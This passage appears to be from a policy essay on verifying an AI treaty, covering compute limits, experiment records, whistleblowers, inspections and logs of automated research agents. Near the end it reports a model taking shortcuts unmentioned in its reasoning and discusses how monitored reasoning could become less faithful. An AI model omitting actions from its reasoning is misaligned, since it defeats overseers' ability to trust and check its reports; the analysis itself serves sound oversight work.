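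A treaty could lower its limit on computing on a schedule. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, calls its numbers best guesses and suggests that such details might belong outside the treaty, as they do for nuclear safeguards. Officials could then presumably change them without a new treaty. But a lower limit would cover more harmless work, and CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* warns that tying strict rules to computing gives developers a strong incentive to count it in ways that avoid those rules.

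Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably can't indefinitely prevent everyone from using a given amount of computing or reaching a given capability. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Quantity is a more durable sign of prohibited work in chemistry, because the lethal dose of sarin stays the same while the computing needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year.

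### Experiment records and their secrets

A project's history is probably the best written evidence of its purpose. A laboratory that trains ten versions of a model has to choose which to develop further. If it keeps choosing the most honest version even when another writes better software, that supports its claim to be doing alignment research. If it drops every version that scores worse on programming, the claim looks weaker. An inspector could also compare the original plan with what the laboratory did later, as the judges did in the whaling case.

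These records are also among the company's most valuable assets. A competitor who read them would learn which ideas had worked and, almost as usefully, which had failed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that this conflict between inspection and secrecy occurs throughout arms control, because access that reassures one side may expose the other side's secrets. Better analysis software makes the conflict worse, since software that is good at detecting violations will probably also be good at inferring things inspectors have no right to know.

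Daley's example is the nuclear test ban that the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspections.

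Negotiators on AI might reach a similar compromise by agreeing to count chips and limit large training runs but leaving out small-scale research, because checking it would expose too much. For now, companies reveal much less than either kind of treaty would require. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. They would have no better way to judge a claim that an experiment was for alignment.

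### Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers

Only people can explain the purpose of research directly. Article IX of the November draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones. The officials could also monitor where those researchers work and place auditors in organisations whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from restricted research". The United States already posts two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

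An embedded auditor could learn things that no sensor would detect, for example by attending the meeting where a product division explained why it was paying half the cost of a safety experiment. The auditor would also learn the company's technical secrets, so the objection about exposure applies here too.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to developing the most advanced models. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors credited on several well-known models, including 287 for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A violation that so many people knew about would be hard to keep secret, although the Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands and Western governments learned how large it was only when a director defected.

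A treaty can make it easier for whistleblowers to report violations. Article X would forbid retaliation against them, cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting, and offer asylum to them and their families. Baker and colleagues also propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared, so that an engineer could notice if the company had described a project falsely.

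Testimony from employees seems likely to work better for exposing a hidden data centre than a disguised purpose. An employee who discovers that a factory is filling shells with nerve agent can be sure that something is wrong, but a researcher who learns that the sales department is pleased with an honesty experiment may think nothing of it. Colleagues may also sincerely disagree about what the experiment was for. Interviewers could compare their accounts, but would find it hard to distinguish differences of opinion from lies.

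Article X also provides for challenge inspections, modeled on those in the chemical convention. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, much sooner than the chemical convention requires. However, an inspection under the chemical convention goes ahead unless a large majority of the Executive Council votes to stop it, while one under the AI draft would need the consensus of its own council. The United States and China would at first be that council's only members, so either could block an inspection of itself.

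| Evidence | Quantity | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Capacity only | No | No |
| Power and network sensors | Roughly | Training or running, at best | No |
| Reruns of declared work | Yes | Yes | Only through what the training rewards |
| Experiment records | Partly | Yes | Often, from which results the laboratory pursued |
| Interviews, auditors, whistleblowers | Roughly | Yes | Yes, if people know it and will tell |

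Baker and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence. They describe six largely independent "layers", three that use technology and three that rely on people and on national intelligence agencies. Suppose that each layer has a 50% chance of detecting a violation. Six independent layers would together detect it with a probability of:

> 1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%

The three technical layers would do very little to detect a violation that consists only of a false purpose. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews and spies. If each had a 50% chance of detecting the violation, their combined chance would be at most 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, and probably less, because all three would often depend on the same few employees.

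### When agents do the research

Automated research weakens some of this evidence and strengthens some of it. Scher and colleagues write that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. They warn that the second task will get harder as models improve, and might become impossible.

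One reason is that research agents use little computing compared with a data centre's other work. Suppose each of the 200 agents produces 50 tokens a second for two weeks, using a model that takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token:

> 200 × 50 × (14 × 86,400) × (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

A data centre with 10,000 H100s could do about 5,000 times as much computing in the same period. The agents' experiments would add to the total, but they are small training runs that could be spread over two weeks. The type of work would not stand out either, because a research agent and a customer's programming assistant both run a model that writes code. Inspectors could identify the research only from what the agents read and wrote.

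Automation also removes witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect people to remain as managers, as overseers and as the staff who build and maintain data centres. But a technician who replaces cooling pumps knows roughly how much computing a site does, not what it is for, so the remaining witnesses may be those who know least about its purpose. Baker and colleagues mention that companies could train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but note that people could remove this behaviour or never add it. Someone would still have to decide to remove it or leave it out, and a person involved could report that.

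The main advantage for inspectors of AI research is that they could have better evidence of intent than most chemical inspectors have had, because people have to give agents instructions and computers can keep them. A human researcher may forget by March why the team changed direction in January, or remember a flattering version. Inspectors could read in a log that the operator asked for methods to make a model admit its mistakes, that on the tenth day the agents found a way to train with less compute, and that the operator told them an hour later to pursue it. The log would also contain the score the agents were trying to raise.

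An instruction shows only what the operator chose to write. "Improve this model's reliability" could describe either permitted or banned research, and an operator who expects inspectors to read the log will write with them in mind. Inspectors would learn more from later instructions and from what the operator did with the results.

The volume of the logs is another problem. In the example above, the agents produce about 12 billion tokens, or roughly 9 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need 300 years to read them. Inspectors would need AI systems to search the logs, and both sides would have to trust those systems. Daley's argument suggests that a system that can find a prohibited purpose in a company's logs can also find its trade secrets.

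A log may include the model's reasoning, the text in which many current models work through a problem before they act. This text may leave out things the model did, so inspectors could be misled if they read it as a direct record of intention. In October 2026, for example, Google reported that a model had taken shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning.

A treaty that treated AI agents' written reasoning as proof of a violation would give companies a reason to prefer models whose reasoning looked innocent, which could make omissions from that reasoning more common. Inspectors could still use the reasoning as a lead, but the commands the agents ran, the files they changed and the experiments they launched are better evidence, because inspectors can compare them with the results.

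Logs are useful only if they are complete. Baker and colleagues suggest that two of their technical layers, chip security features and devices that read the data passing between chips, might eventually keep an advanced model inside monitored clusters, so that inspectors would know of every use. This is one of the few proposals that would apply to small-scale use of a powerful model, but it depends on some of the least mature technology.

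### Closer to chemistry or to biology

| Question | Chemistry | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors measure a stock? | Yes, with some error | Hardly, because it grows | Chips, yes; models and methods, no |
| How little is dangerous? | About a tonne for one attack | A few vials, once grown | A very large training run, but less each year |
| Does the type reveal the purpose? | For sarin, nearly always; for phosgene, no | Rarely | Sometimes, from what the training rewards |
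| Do permitted and prohibited work share equipment? | Often | Almost always | Almost always |
| What is left when the work ends? | Residues, sometimes for years | Often nothing | Whatever records the operator kept |
| What secrets could inspectors learn? | Industrial processes | Valuable strains, gaps in defences | Models, data and training methods |

Large training runs could be inspected much as chemical production is, because they need a lot of specialised equipment from a few suppliers, and inspectors can estimate how much of it a site has used. A treaty could include thresholds, declarations and inspections much like those the OPCW oversees. Inspectors could expect to catch large violations more reliably than small ones.

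Research that makes training cheaper or better resembles biology more than chemistry. A new method can start in a small experiment, spread by copying and run on the same machines as permitted work. Automated research is closer still to biology, because a saved copy of a capable model is much like a frozen vial of a pathogen. It takes up almost no space, and its owner can quickly run thousands of copies. A ban on making AI more capable has to cover research as well as large training runs, so biology is the better guide to most of what its inspectors would face.

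Politics might make inspections slightly easier to agree on for AI research than for chemical and biological weapons. Uppsala University (2026) finds that agreements among many countries have weaker verification than agreements between two, even for equally dangerous weapons. Each of the weapons conventions has about 190 members. The November draft would also invite every country to join, but it relies heavily on the United States and China. Each would run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned. Two rivals with strong intelligence agencies might accept deeper inspections of each other than either would accept from a large organisation.

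The biggest technical difference from biology is that computers can record their own use. A biological inspector who arrives after a plant has sterilised its tanks may find nothing, but an inspector of AI research could find a complete history of every experiment. The treaty would have to require these records from the beginning and have them stored where the laboratory could not change them. It would also need a rule for missing records. Otherwise, a laboratory that lost two weeks of logs in a software failure could come under the same suspicion as Iraq did over growth medium it could not account for.
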